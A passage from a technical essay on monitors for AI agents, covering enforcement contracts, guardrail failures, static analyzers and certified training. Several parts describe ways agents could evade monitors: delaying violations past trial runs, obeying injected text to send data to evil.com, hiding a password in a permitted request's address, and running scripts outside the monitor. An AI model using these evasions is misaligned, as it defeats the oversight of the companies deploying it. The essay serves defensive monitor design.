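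Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle for the "never" rule comes from adversaries and is rare in typical programs. The simulation supports this for random programs, but it left out programs whose true status could not be established, and a long-delayed violation would be most likely among those. It gives little information about programs written by agents, which are not random. An agent that wants to get past a test can delay a violation until the test is over. A company that relies on trial runs should therefore keep the monitor on during the real run.

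### Enforcement without trusting the model

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies the idea of stopping named actions to agents that test websites for weaknesses. Such an agent must be able to attack its client's systems but nobody else's, so training it to refuse attacks would defeat its purpose.

In the example, the client permits tests on any address ending in example.com. The agent may only read pages and may not submit forms, access local files or start other programs. It may make up to 10,000 requests, and its reports may go only to the client's dashboard. Under the contract, each proposed action must meet five conditions: its target is in scope, its type is on the allowed list, its type is not on the forbidden list, the budget is not used up, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient.

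Suppose a page on the client's site redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor permits the request for the original page but blocks the request to the new address, which is out of scope. Now suppose another page contains hidden text telling the agent to send everything it has found to evil.com. The agent may obey, but the monitor can block the request based on the address alone, without detecting the manipulation.

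David and colleagues prove that every sequence of actions that passes the monitor satisfies the contract. An empty sequence satisfies it, and each later action is added only if it meets all five conditions given what has already happened. A blocked action leaves the sequence unchanged. The proof covers every possible sequence of proposed actions, so it holds whatever the model does, even if the model is hostile or under an attacker's control. David and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

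The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and reads it correctly. David and colleagues divide this assumption into three obligations. Every real action must produce an accurate record. The record must reach the monitor before the action happens, and a refusal must prevent the action. The record must also list every disclosure that the contract is meant to control. Lean cannot check any of these obligations, because they concern the installed system.

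A monitor in the operating system's kernel can observe where a connection goes, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form. The monitor therefore has to examine the request before it is encrypted. An address ending in example.com may also lead to a server that belongs to another company, so the contract has to refer to an up-to-date list of the machines behind the names.

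The monitor also cannot detect anything the record leaves out. In this example the record contains the server, the type of request and its size, but not the rest of the web address. If the contract permits requests to an outside server that supplies fonts or scripts, the agent could put a stolen password in the address of one of those requests. The monitor would treat it like any other request for a font unless the software that makes the record declared the disclosure. David and colleagues exclude message contents, signals hidden in timing and the agent's intentions from their guarantee. A company can add the full address to the record, but it then needs a rule for recognising a password in the address.

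The agent must also have no way to act that bypasses the monitor. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) counts as part of the agent every process that runs on its behalf, including the code that drives the model and any program this code starts. Otherwise a company could monitor every tool call and still miss a payment made by a script the agent left running. David and colleagues reach the same conclusion about agents that install new tools. If a tool can access the network or the hardware directly, the theorem no longer applies, so new tools have to run in a sandbox.

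### Data that never reached the monitor

The software between an agent and its monitor can fail to deliver what the monitor needs, even without an attack. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 such cases in 11 groups of projects that developers use to build and check language-model applications.

One case occurred in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to such applications. A developer could configure it to block outputs that match a text pattern, such as the format of a password. The detector found the pattern and returned a match, but the toolkit lacked the code that turns a match into a decision to block, so the output went out anyway. The application didn't crash, and the check was still switched on. A later version added the missing code.

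Liao confirmed each case with a canary, a harmless marker that the monitor should react to. Liao ran the canary through the part of the software that developers had repaired, using the versions from before and after the repair. The old version of NeMo Guardrails let the canary through, and the new version blocked it.

Other failures broke the path at different points. A request might carry the user's text in a new field while the monitor kept reading the old one. A tool call might appear in two places, and the monitor might read a harmless description in one while the real instruction was in the other. Or the software might start streaming answers, so that the monitor ran its check before the stream existed. In 14 of the 18 cases, the failure reached an enforcement step, such as blocking an output or interrupting a tool call. In the other four, it affected what evaluators, safety prompts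 or logs received.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), which deals with passing security information between an agent's components, contains a theorem that covers many of these failures. If a verdict depends on a field that an earlier component drops, two cases that need opposite verdicts will look the same to the component that decides. The passport app had this problem when it stored clear and blurred scans as the same thumbnail. A monitor that can't tell the two cases apart can stay sound only by refusing both. The monitors that Liao studied allowed such cases because they treated missing evidence as the absence of a violation.

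The 18 cases don't show how common such failures are, because Liao looked for cases with public repairs and exactly reproducible results, which leaves out failures nobody has noticed. A check of 55 randomly chosen software changes confirmed no such failures, and a later review of 300 recent proposals for changes confirmed one more. The cases show that a proof about a detector, or a measured error rate for it, may not hold for the product that contains it. In five cases, Liao also ran ordinary functional tests, which passed despite the fault. A company can catch many such faults by sending canaries through every known route after each update and checking that the monitor blocks them. This supports the assumption of complete interception but doesn't prove it, because there may be routes nobody thought of.

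### Rule-based monitors and language models

A monitor that applies explicit rules can be sound in the full sense. The company needs a decidable policy about recorded actions, a proof that the monitor accepts only what the policy permits, and good evidence that the records are complete and accurate. The spending cap meets these conditions if every payment passes through the monitor.

Such a monitor can also use human or machine judgement, but its guarantee then covers less. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor with a core proved correct in Lean. For some actions, the monitor requires a reviewer's approval. It checks that the approval exists and has not already been used, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. Ray proves more generally that monitors with access to outside judges can enforce exactly those safety properties that an algorithm could decide given the judges' answers. The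 company can therefore have a sound monitor for "no email leaves unless the judge has approved it", but that monitor is sound for "no email with personal data leaves" only if the judge never approves such an email by mistake.

Soundness for each action also guarantees little about the task as a whole. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that even where enforcement caught as many as 94% of individually unsafe actions, in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

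We are far from being able to prove that a monitor is sound when it is itself a language model. Most rules that need a language model to check them, such as a ban on misleading customers, have no exact definition to prove soundness against. Even with one, the proof would have to cover every text the model might receive, and there are too many to try. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy with infinitely many forbidden texts, no algorithm can take a guard's code and always determine correctly whether the guard is sound. Particular guards can still be proved sound. The interval analyzer has such a proof because its designers built it from steps that they could prove sound one at a time, but training a language model does not produce such steps.

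A company can get a calibrated limit on misses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that this limit depends on new cases resembling the calibration examples. The limit can never be zero. According to *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, a certificate based on *n* examples cannot go below 1/(*n* + 1), so certifying a miss rate of one in a million would take at least 999,999 examples. Calling such a monitor sound would be misleading. An accurate description would give its miss rate, the kind of cases it was tested on and the confidence in the figure.

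A language model can still contribute to a sound monitor if the company asks it for proofs instead of verdicts and uses a small, sound checker to verify them, as in the proposal for the Linux kernel. If the model makes a mistake or tries to deceive the checker, the checker rejects the proof and the program does not run, so the model's errors cause only false alarms. This method does not work for a ban on misleading customers, because the model cannot write a proof that the ban has been followed.

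## What refining the analyzer does to the set of violations

A sound monitor's only mistakes are false alarms, so making it more precise should remove alarms and never add any. This can be proved under one condition, which real analyzers sometimes violate. When they do, an upgrade can reject programs that the old version accepted.

### Why a finer analyzer raises fewer alarms

Suppose versions 3 and 4 of the company's analyzer are both sound for the spending cap. For a program *p*, let *R*(*p*) be the states that *p* can really reach, and let *D*₃(*p*) and *D*₄(*p*) be the states that the two versions' descriptions cover. Suppose also that version 4's description lies inside version 3's for every program. Then

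*R*(*p*) ⊆ *D*₄(*p*) ⊆ *D*₃(*p*).

Each version accepts a program when its description lies inside *Q*, the states with a total of at most 100. If *D*₃(*p*) lies inside *Q*, so does *D*₄(*p*), which means that version 4 accepts every program that version 3 accepts. If *p* can overspend, *R*(*p*) contains a state outside *Q*. Both descriptions contain that state too, so both versions reject *p*. Therefore

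programs that can overspend ⊆ version 4's alarms ⊆ version 3's alarms.

Every alarm the upgrade removes was false, and any remaining alarm may be true or false. The set of programs that can overspend stays the same, because it depends only on what the programs do and on the cap.

In the payment example, let version 3 keep one interval for each payment, and let version 4 keep the same intervals plus one for the sum of the two payments. For program A, which pays x and then 60 − x, version 4 works out that the sum is always 60:

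| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total according to version 3 | [0, 120] | [0, 120] | [0, 80] |
| Total according to version 4 | [60, 60] | [0, 120] | [0, 80] |
| Verdict of version 3 | false alarm | true alarm | correct acceptance |
| Verdict of version 4 | correct acceptance | true alarm | correct acceptance |

Version 4's description of program A covers only the pairs of payments that can occur. Version 3's description of program B already contained no impossible pairs, so version 4's is no tighter, and no sound upgrade will clear program B.

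### Testing improves in the opposite direction

A testing tool tries only some of a program's runs, so a better tool tries more of them and finds more violations. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues point out in *Varieties of Static Analyzers* that such tools can prove that a program has errors but usually not that it has none.

A company that uses both tests and a conservative analyzer gets a lower and an upper bound on the number of programs that can overspend. If tests show that 8 of 1,000 stored programs can overspend and the analyzer rejects 50, the true number is between 8 and 50. A year later, better tests might find 11 in the same collection while a better analyzer rejects only 20. The programs haven't changed, but a manager who looked only at the test results would think the agents had got worse, and one who looked only at the rejections would think they had improved.

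### When an upgrade adds alarms

For programs without loops, designers can make sure that version 4's description lies inside version 3's by checking one kind of instruction at a time. Each step in version 4 must be at least as tight as the matching step in version 3, and starting from a tighter description must never lead to a wider result. Widening, which the analyzer uses on loops, breaks the second requirement. Since it replaces a growing upper bound with infinity,

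[0, 1] ∇ [0, 2] = [0, ∞), but [0, 2] ∇ [0, 2] = [0, 2].

The tighter starting point, [0, 1], leads to a much wider result.

Giving an analyzer better information can make it fail. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) describes a program that moves through a circular list from position 0 to position 42 and then back to 0, sometimes staying where it is. If the analyzer is given the exact starting position, 0, the upper bound grows in the first round, widening sends it to infinity, and further passes do not recover the limit of 42. If the analyzer is given only a range of starting positions, from 0 to 42, the interval [0, 42] is stable immediately.

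A finer domain can have the same effect. Convex polygons are finer than intervals because they can describe any area with straight sides and no dents, whereas two intervals describe only upright rectangles. In another of Monniaux's examples, a variable i switches between 0 and 1, and j counts the rounds since i was last 1. Intervals can prove that i is never above 1, provided the analyzer delays widening by one round. The polygon has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, *n*), where *n* grows every round. Its slanted side moves as *n* grows, so widening drops it. Only that side kept i at or below 1, so the polygon analysis ends up with no upper limit on i.

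None of this makes the analyzer unsound. *A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) describes widening as a guess based on the first few rounds, which the analyzer then checks, so a bad guess can cause only false alarms. Designers can improve the guesses by having the analyzer move to the next number on a list of thresholds instead of jumping to infinity. A threshold of 42 would solve the problem with the circular list. For some domains, as Monniaux explains, an analyzer can avoid guessing by solving equations for the tightest stable description, though this takes more computation.

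Some upgrades replace a domain with one that is neither finer nor coarser. Suppose version 4 dropped intervals and recorded only exact equations between amounts. It would accept program A, because the two payments always add up to 60. But it would reject program C, which makes two independent payments of at most 40, because no equation connects them. An analyzer that uses intervals accepts C and rejects A. Neither analyzer's alarms are a subset of the other's, so switching between them would clear some suppliers' programs and block others.

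Even when the new domain is finer, a time limit can make the new version reject programs that the old one accepted. According to Cousot and colleagues, the time needed for octagons, a domain that bounds the sums and differences of pairs of variables, grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables makes the analysis take about eight times as long. For polyhedra, which generalize convex polygons to many variables, the time grows exponentially in practice. If version 4 rejects any program that it cannot finish analyzing in a minute, it may reject a long but simple program that version 3 accepted in a second.

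The company can avoid all these lost acceptances by keeping version 3 and raising an alarm only if both versions reject, as it could with two different eBPF analyzers. To save time, it can run version 3 first and send only the rejected programs to version 4. Monniaux's work on processor memory used this order, running fast approximate analyses first and a slower exact one on the cases they left undecided.

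Repairing a soundness bug is different because the company has to stop using the old version. Suppose version 3 left out the payment service's fee of 15 per transfer. Adding the fee changes the description of program C from [0, 80] to [30, 110], so the repaired version rejects the program. The new alarm is correct because the program could already exceed the cap before the repair.

A repair can also add false alarms. Cousot and colleagues describe an instruction that stores a value in whichever variable a pointer refers to. If a sound analyzer cannot determine which of 1,000 variables that is, it has to assume any of them may have changed, and it loses much of what it had established about them. Some tools skip such instructions to avoid raising too many alarms. A company that replaces one of these tools with a sound analyzer should expect many more alarms and should recheck the programs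 the old tool accepted.

### The point at which refinement stops helping

Giacobazzi and colleagues showed that an alarm is always true if the domain can express the policy exactly and the analysis is complete for the program, meaning that the calculation itself loses no information. No sound refinement can then remove the alarm, and a finer domain would only take longer to give the same result. Intervals meet both conditions for program B and the spending cap.

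Completeness depends on the question as well as the program. Intervals are enough to determine whether the first payment in program A can exceed 60, but not whether the total can exceed 100. In 2000, Roberto Giacobazzi, Francesco Ranzato and Francesca Scozzari showed that, under a mild mathematical condition, any domain has a smallest extension that makes it complete for a given operation. Designers can therefore aim to add to the domain only what a question requires.

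The designers can find the missing description by working backwards from the policy, which requires x + y ≤ 100, where x and y are the two payments. On a graph, the region that satisfies this is the square of possible payments with its upper right corner cut off, so a pair of intervals cannot describe it. If the designers add this region to the domain, the analyzer can record that all of program A's payment pairs lie inside it, calculate a total of at most 100 and accept A. It still rejects program B, because some of B's pairs lie outside the region.

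This is a smaller addition than the fact that x + y = 60, and it still removes the false alarm. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) discusses a similar choice. A failed completeness check shows where the analysis lost information, and adding "q implies p" to the domain is enough to fix this, although earlier work had added the more detailed "q if and only if p". But in the payment example, the smaller addition depends on the cap. If the company lowered the cap to 80, the analyzer would need a new region, while x + y = 60 works for any cap of 60 or more.

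No procedure can always tell whether refinement has reached this point for a given program. Carpenter and Giacobazzi partly avoid this problem by changing the programs instead of the analyzer. They show that, for a given domain and set of starting states, a procedure can list a family of programs on which the analysis loses nothing, and that any other such program computes the same thing as one in the list. The result is theoretical, but it supports asking agents to write programs in a form that the analyzer handles well.

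### Refinement guided by false counterexamples

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is an automatic method for deciding which distinctions to add to the domain. When the analyzer raises an alarm, CEGAR extracts a suspected violation, the counterexample, and checks whether the program could produce it. If it could, the alarm is true and the search ends. If not, CEGAR adds a distinction that rules out the counterexample and runs the analysis again.

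For program B, the suspected violation might be two payments of 60. Setting both amounts to 60 produces it, so the method reports a true alarm. For program A, the same violation is impossible, because when x is 60 the second payment is 0. If the method then adds to its analysis the fact that the payments add up to 60, the next round accepts the program. If it adds only that (60, 60) is impossible, it will next check (60, 59), then (59, 60), and may need to go through all 210 pairs that add up to more than 100.

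With larger ranges, the second kind of learning may never finish in practice. Cousot and colleagues give the example of a program that increases two counters together from 0 to about two billion, then asserts that they are equal. SLAM, an analyzer that used CEGAR, ruled out a false counterexample for the value 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, without finding the general relation between the counters. Astrée, an analyzer for flight-control software that can record bounds on the difference between two variables, raised no alarm on this program.

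Astrée's advantage here comes partly from its infinite domains. CEGAR tools of this type work with a finite set of descriptions at each stage and enlarge it as they go. *Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1992) had shown that infinite domains with widening are more powerful than finite ones. But widening can make a finer analysis do worse, so designers who want the extra power have to accept less predictable upgrades or keep the old version as a backup.

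### Astrée

Astrée's developers refined the analyzer for years while the policy stayed the same. Work began in November 2001, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The policy forbids a program written in C from ever committing a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. The programs control aircraft by repeatedly reading sensors, calculating, sending commands and waiting for the next clock tick.

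Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so in principle every alarm on it was false. They picked some alarms, traced each to its cause, changed the analyzer and ran it again. One cause often led to many alarms later in the program, so a single change typically removed dozens, and sometimes hundreds.

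Sometimes the domain could already express the missing fact, but one of the steps was too coarse. For example, if X is in [0, 1], ordinary interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 1] for X − 0.2X, because it treats the two occurrences of X as unrelated, as version 3 does with the payments in program A. Blanchet and colleagues had Astrée simplify the expression to 0.8X first, which gives [0, 0.8].

In other cases they had to add a domain. Octagons supplied missing relations between pairs of numbers. Decision trees linked yes-or-no variables to numbers. The analyzer needs that link when a program records in one variable whether X is zero and later checks that variable before dividing by X. Ellipsoids described digital filters, which smooth sensor signals. Neither intervals nor octagons can bound the filters' values well.

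The developers also had to limit the analyzer's running time. On the main program, Astrée used 2,600 octagons, each covering about four variables, but only 400 of them improved the result. Using only those 400 cut the analysis from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes. When the developers let each decision tree include as many yes-or-no variables as seemed relevant, some trees had 36 and the analysis became very slow, so they set a limit of three per tree.

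Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, report how they used the analyzer as engineers at Airbus. Their program first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used piece of code in which Astrée widened too often. Its developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. The engineers then told Astrée to analyze an interpolation function separately for each position in its table, and 11 alarms remained. The results for the main programs are:

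| Program | Lines of code | Alarms before | Alarms after | Time for one analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues' main program | 132,000 | 1,200 | 11, or 3 for some versions | 1 h 40 min, or 40 min with fewer octagons |
| Airbus A340 flight control, November 2003 | 132,000 | not reported | 0 | 1 h 20 min |
| Delmas and Souyris's program | about 200,000 | 467 | 0 | about 6 h |

One of the last 11 alarms in Delmas and Souyris's program was for a real error. The program checked that the values in two hardware registers were large enough, then read both registers again to divide by their sum. The hardware could change the values between the two readings, so the sum could be zero. The company's payment program would have had the same flaw if it had looked up the stock twice. No sound refinement could have removed this alarm, so reaching zero alarms required changing the program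 or the assumptions about its inputs.

Delmas and Souyris also describe how the number of alarms can mislead. After warning that an instruction might write outside an array, Astrée assumes that the program stops whenever the error occurs, because nobody can predict what would happen next. It therefore does not warn about later errors that the first one might cause. Because a true alarm can hide others in this way, the engineers had to investigate every alarm. They also found that Astrée is not monotonic. An alarm on the full program may disappear when an engineer analyzes the relevant piece separately. This rarely happens, and it suggests but does not prove that the alarm is false.

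Refining an analyzer for one family of programs does not make it exact for all programs. Cousot and colleagues show a short program that does a risky division only if 7y² − 1 = x² for whole numbers x and y. No such numbers exist, but Astrée cannot prove this and raises a false alarm. Refinement may also have to start again for a different kind of aviation software. *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR, describes AstréeA, a version of Astrée for software that runs several tasks at once. After four years of work, AstréeA could analyze a 1.6-million-line program, but it raised many alarms, and its developers planned to refine it step by step as they had done with Astrée.

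Under a policy that follows the current monitor, the main program in Blanchet and colleagues' study would have gone from 1,200 violations to 11 through changes to the analyzer alone. The drop therefore measured progress in program analysis and would have been a poor measure of the programmers' work.

### Effects under the four views

Suppose the company replaces version 3 with version 4, that both are sound, and that version 4's alarms are a subset of version 3's. The effect on the company's records depends on what its policy counts as a violation:

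| A violation depends on | Violations already on record | Programs submitted after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | No change. Program B was a violation and program A never was. | The same programs are violations as before, with fewer false alarms to investigate. |
| frozen version 3 | No change. Program A stays on record. | Programs like A are still violations until the company amends the policy. |
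| the current version | Program A stays on record if each program is judged by the version in use that day. It comes off if the company judges old programs again. | Programs like A comply, and programs like B do not. |
| behaviour, with tolerated error rates for the monitor | No change. The error rates measured for version 3 still describe version 3. | On the same mix of programs, the false alarm rate falls or stays the same. The company has to measure it again. |

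The pattern in the table need not hold for a language model used as a judge. A new judge can have lower rates of both misses and false alarms, for example because better information improves the tradeoff between them, and still miss an email that the old judge caught. Lower error rates therefore don't guarantee that the new judge's misses are a subset of the old one's.

If the company compares alarms from different years, it needs to separate the effect of upgrading the analyzer from any change in the agents. Suppose version 3 rejected 40 programs last year and version 4 rejected 15 this year, out of the same number submitted. The company can run version 3 on this year's programs too. If version 3 rejects 35, the upgrade accounts for 20 of the 25 fewer alarms, and the other 5 reflect a change in what the agents submitted. Those 5 may still come from a change in how the agents write programs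 rather than in what the programs do.

### Whether last year's rejection was ever a violation

Suppose version 3 rejected program A last year and the company recorded a violation. This year version 4 accepts the same program. Version 4's proof covers every possible run of the program, so if the cap, the payment service and the possible amounts have not changed, program A could not have overspent last year either. On the behavioural view, the company has discovered that its record was wrong from the start.

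If the policy named version 3, the agent did break it, and version 4's proof doesn't change that. The agent is closer to a driver who was fined before the council raised the speed limit. But the council changed its mind about what to allow, whereas the company has always allowed spending of up to 100 and has only learned more about the program. The company therefore has a stronger reason to cancel the penalty, even if it leaves the breach on record.

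A policy that follows the current version of the analyzer has to specify which date determines the version. If each program is judged by the version in use at the time, last year's violation stands even though an identical program complies this year, but the verdicts are at least stable. If old programs are judged again after every upgrade, an engineer's work can turn an agent's violation into compliance a year later. A soundness repair could do the reverse and turn an accepted program into a violation, although the agent had followed the rule as well as anyone could at the time.

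The company can avoid most of these problems by recording separately that version 3 rejected the program and whether the program could overspend. The first entry never changes. The second can start as "unknown" and change to "no" when a better analyzer proves that the program could not overspend, or to "yes" when someone finds a run that breaks the cap. The company could then run each upgraded analyzer on the programs it had rejected. Acceptance by a sound analyzer is enough to change the second entry to "no", but a new alarm after a repair is not enough to change it to "yes", because the alarm may be false.

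### Changing the rule during a run

An upgrade may also happen while an agent is halfway through a task. A run-time monitor usually keeps a short summary of the past, such as the total spent so far, rather than a complete log. If the company changes the rule, the summary may lack information the new rule requires.

In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) work out when a monitor can switch to a new rule using only its summary of the history and then give the same verdicts as if it had applied the new rule from the beginning. (This is Joshua Schneider, not the Schneider who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*.) Otherwise the monitor must replay the whole history under the new rule, which takes time and is possible only if somebody has stored it.

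In the main example, a public registry has to notify people within 30 days of processing their data, and a new law shortens this to 15 days. The monitor already stores the time of the earliest processing not yet followed by a notification. It can check the time elapsed since then against either limit, so switching to the new limit always works.

Suppose the new rule is that each notification must be followed by another within 30 days. In one history, there is a notification on day 0 and nothing since. In another, nothing has happened. Under the old rule, the monitor has the same summary of both on day 30, because no data is waiting for a notification. On day 31, only the first history breaks the new rule. The switch is impossible because the summary does not distinguish the two histories.

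Hublet and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle. A switch is possible if and only if all histories that look the same to the old monitor also look the same to the new one. The passport app's monitor had a similar limit, because it could not give different verdicts on worlds that produced the same observation.

Their result covers monitors that keep a separate summary for each part of a rule, as most existing tools do, so it also depends on how the rule is written. Suppose a payment needs approval from the purchasing manager or the finance manager. One monitor stores whether each manager has approved. Another stores only whether at least one has. Both enforce the same rule, but only the first can switch to a rule that requires the finance manager's approval.

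Before the company adopts a new rule, it can check whether a switch from the old one is possible. A computer can always decide this for rules in the logic that Hublet and colleagues study. If the rules concern only the order of events, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. With time limits measured in whole units, it is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still. With continuous time, the worst-case effort grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. For simple rules, a person can often see the answer. For example, a monitor that keeps a running total can switch from a cap of 100 to a cap of 80, but not to a limit of 50 per supplier, because it has no record of who received the money.

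Switching to a new rule can be unfair even when it is technically possible. If the registry processed someone's data 20 days before the notification deadline dropped to 15 days, the notification is overdue as soon as the new rule takes effect, although the registry was within the law the day before. Similarly, an agent that has spent 90 under a cap of 100 is over the limit as soon as the cap falls to 80. This happens because the monitor must act as if the new rule had applied from the start. To avoid this, a company can apply the new cap only to tasks that start after the change, or let the agent finish its current task under the old cap.

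## What happens when an AI system is trained to pass a fixed analyzer

Instead of upgrading its monitor, a company can freeze it at version 3 and train its agents until the monitor accepts what they write. Ray found that a refusal can change what an agent proposes later in the same task, and training would make such changes permanent. Alarms would become rarer, but the company would have to find out whether its agents had become safer or had only learned to pass the monitor's checks.

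The best-studied case is image classification. Changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice can make an ordinary neural network misclassify a picture. Researchers therefore train networks so that a sound analyzer can prove that no such change alters the answer. They mostly use abstract interpretation, the same theory used to analyze programs. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call it the most popular framework for efficiently analyzing realistic networks.

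### Intervals in a neural network

A linear layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval analysis to these two steps.

If a linear layer computes *Wx* + *b* and each input lies within *r* of a central value *c*, the outputs lie within |*W*|*r* of *Wc* + *b*, where |*W*| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the analyzer can apply it to each end of an interval, which turns [−3, 2] into [0, 2]. Both steps are sound, so the final interval covers every output the network can produce from these inputs.

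Suppose the company uses a tiny network to flag unusual invoices. The input x is the difference between the invoiced price and the list price. A positive score means "ordinary" and a negative one means "unusual". Under the policy, any invoice priced within 1 of the list price must count as ordinary.

```
h1 = ReLU(1 + x)
h2 = ReLU(1 - x)
score = 3 - h1 - h2
```

For x between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 always add up to 2, so the score is 1 and the network complies. The analyzer finds that 1 + x and 1 − x both lie in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves these intervals unchanged. It then calculates that the score lies in [3 − 4, 3 − 0], or [−1, 3], and raises an alarm. As with program A, the analyzer raises a false alarm because separate intervals cannot record that two quantities have a fixed sum.

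### Training until the proof succeeds

Certified training calculates how the lower end of that interval changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to raise it. If a weight w multiplies x in both hidden neurons, they compute ReLU(1 + wx) and ReLU(1 − wx). For w between 0 and 1, the analyzer's lower bound on the score is then 1 − 2w, so training lowers w. Once w falls to 0.4, the bound is 0.2 and the proof succeeds.

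Invoices within 1 of the list price get the same scores as before, but other scores have changed. The original network flagged every invoice more than 2 away from the list price. The new one flags only those more than 5 away, so it treats an invoice that is 3 too high as ordinary. The company now has a proof, but the new network is worse at spotting unusual invoices.

This loss was avoidable. The following network has the same shape and gives the same score as the original for every x:

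```
h1 = ReLU(x - 1)
h2 = ReLU(-x - 1)
score = 1 - h1 - h2
```

For x in [−1, 1], both hidden neurons are zero and the analyzer calculates exactly [1, 1]. Training can reach networks like this if it also adjusts the constants and includes examples of unusual invoices, but it is not guaranteed to.

An image classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. IBP calculates the lowest score the correct category could get and the highest scores the others could get. Training then reduces the error the network would make if all these scores occurred at once. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the original method, which starts with ordinary training and gradually enlarges the permitted change to each pixel while giving the worst-case error more weight.

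Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that networks produced by certified training have fewer active neurons, as in the rewritten invoice network. They also found that networks certified by different methods share many mistakes, so a second certified network may be a poor safeguard against the errors of the first.

### What interval-provable networks can do

In principle, a network need not lose accuracy to become provable. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin δ above zero, there is a ReLU network *n* that approximates the function and that intervals analyze almost exactly. If the function's true range over a box of inputs is [*l*, *u*], the interval *n*♯ that the analyzer calculates for that box satisfies

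[*l* + δ, *u* − δ] ⊆ *n*♯ ⊆ [*l* − δ, *u* + δ].

The proof cuts the function into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and builds a small network for each. Each network ends by clipping its output to its slice, so an imprecise analysis of a slice can add at most the slice's height to the error. For any box, at most two slices can affect each end of the final interval, which keeps the error at each end within δ.

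So if a company has an accurate network, there is another network, about as accurate, for which interval analysis can prove almost everything an exact verifier could prove about the first. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to many other activation functions. But neither result guarantees that training will find such a network.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one category and the outer two in the other. A network with one hidden layer can correctly classify every input less than 1 away from any of these points. They proved that there is no ReLU network of any size for which interval analysis can prove correct classification at all distances below 1.

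The rewritten invoice network has this problem near its boundary at 2. For differences of up to 1.8, the real score is never below 0.2, but the analyzer calculates a lower bound of 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, because h1 and h2 can each reach 0.8, though never on the same invoice. The two theorems are compatible because the first allows an error of δ. For the three points, interval analysis can prove the classification up to a distance of 0.99 for some network, but no single network allows this for every distance below 1.

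Depth also matters. Mirman and colleagues considered points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating categories. They proved that with nine or more points, interval analysis cannot show that any network with a single hidden layer correctly classifies everything within 0.5 of each point.

More precise analyses also have limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers can be analyzed exactly by a method that considers one neuron at a time, even the most precise such method. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), methods that consider several neurons together are also inexact on some networks, regardless of their resources. Rewriting the network in an equivalent form or splitting up the range of inputs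 can make them exact.

Splitting works on the original invoice network. If the analyzer divides [−1, 1] into four equal parts and analyzes them separately, it gets a score in [0.5, 1.5] for each part, which proves compliance. Leading verifiers combine such splitting with bounds tighter than plain intervals. Given enough time, they can settle every case, but the time needed can grow exponentially.

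### The puzzle of loose intervals

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) used several analyses to train the same network to recognise handwritten digits. Tighter analyses generally led to lower certified accuracy, even though they raise fewer false alarms. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which an analyzer proves that no permitted change alters the answer. A higher tightness score means that the analysis could prove more about an ordinary network.

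| Analysis used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

On every network, hBox can prove everything that IBP can, so the best network for hBox must be at least as good as the best for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues proved this and concluded that training had failed to find the best weights for hBox. They traced the failure to two properties of the tighter analyses. Some produce bounds that jump as a weight changes, and some produce bounds that depend on the weights in a complicated way, which makes it easy for training to get stuck.

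*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a jump in DeepPoly's lower bound with a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The network's output is never below 1. DeepPoly's lower bound is 1 when w is zero or negative, but equals w when w is positive. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and rises with w, so training increases w. Lowering w to zero would instead raise the bound to 1. Plain intervals give the correct bound of 1 on both sides of the jump.

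Balauca and colleagues smoothed out such jumps by averaging the error over small random changes to the weights. In their main illustration, this raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88%, compared with 91.23% for ordinary IBP training. Training with a tighter analysis can therefore outperform IBP, but here the gain was only 0.65 percentage points.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

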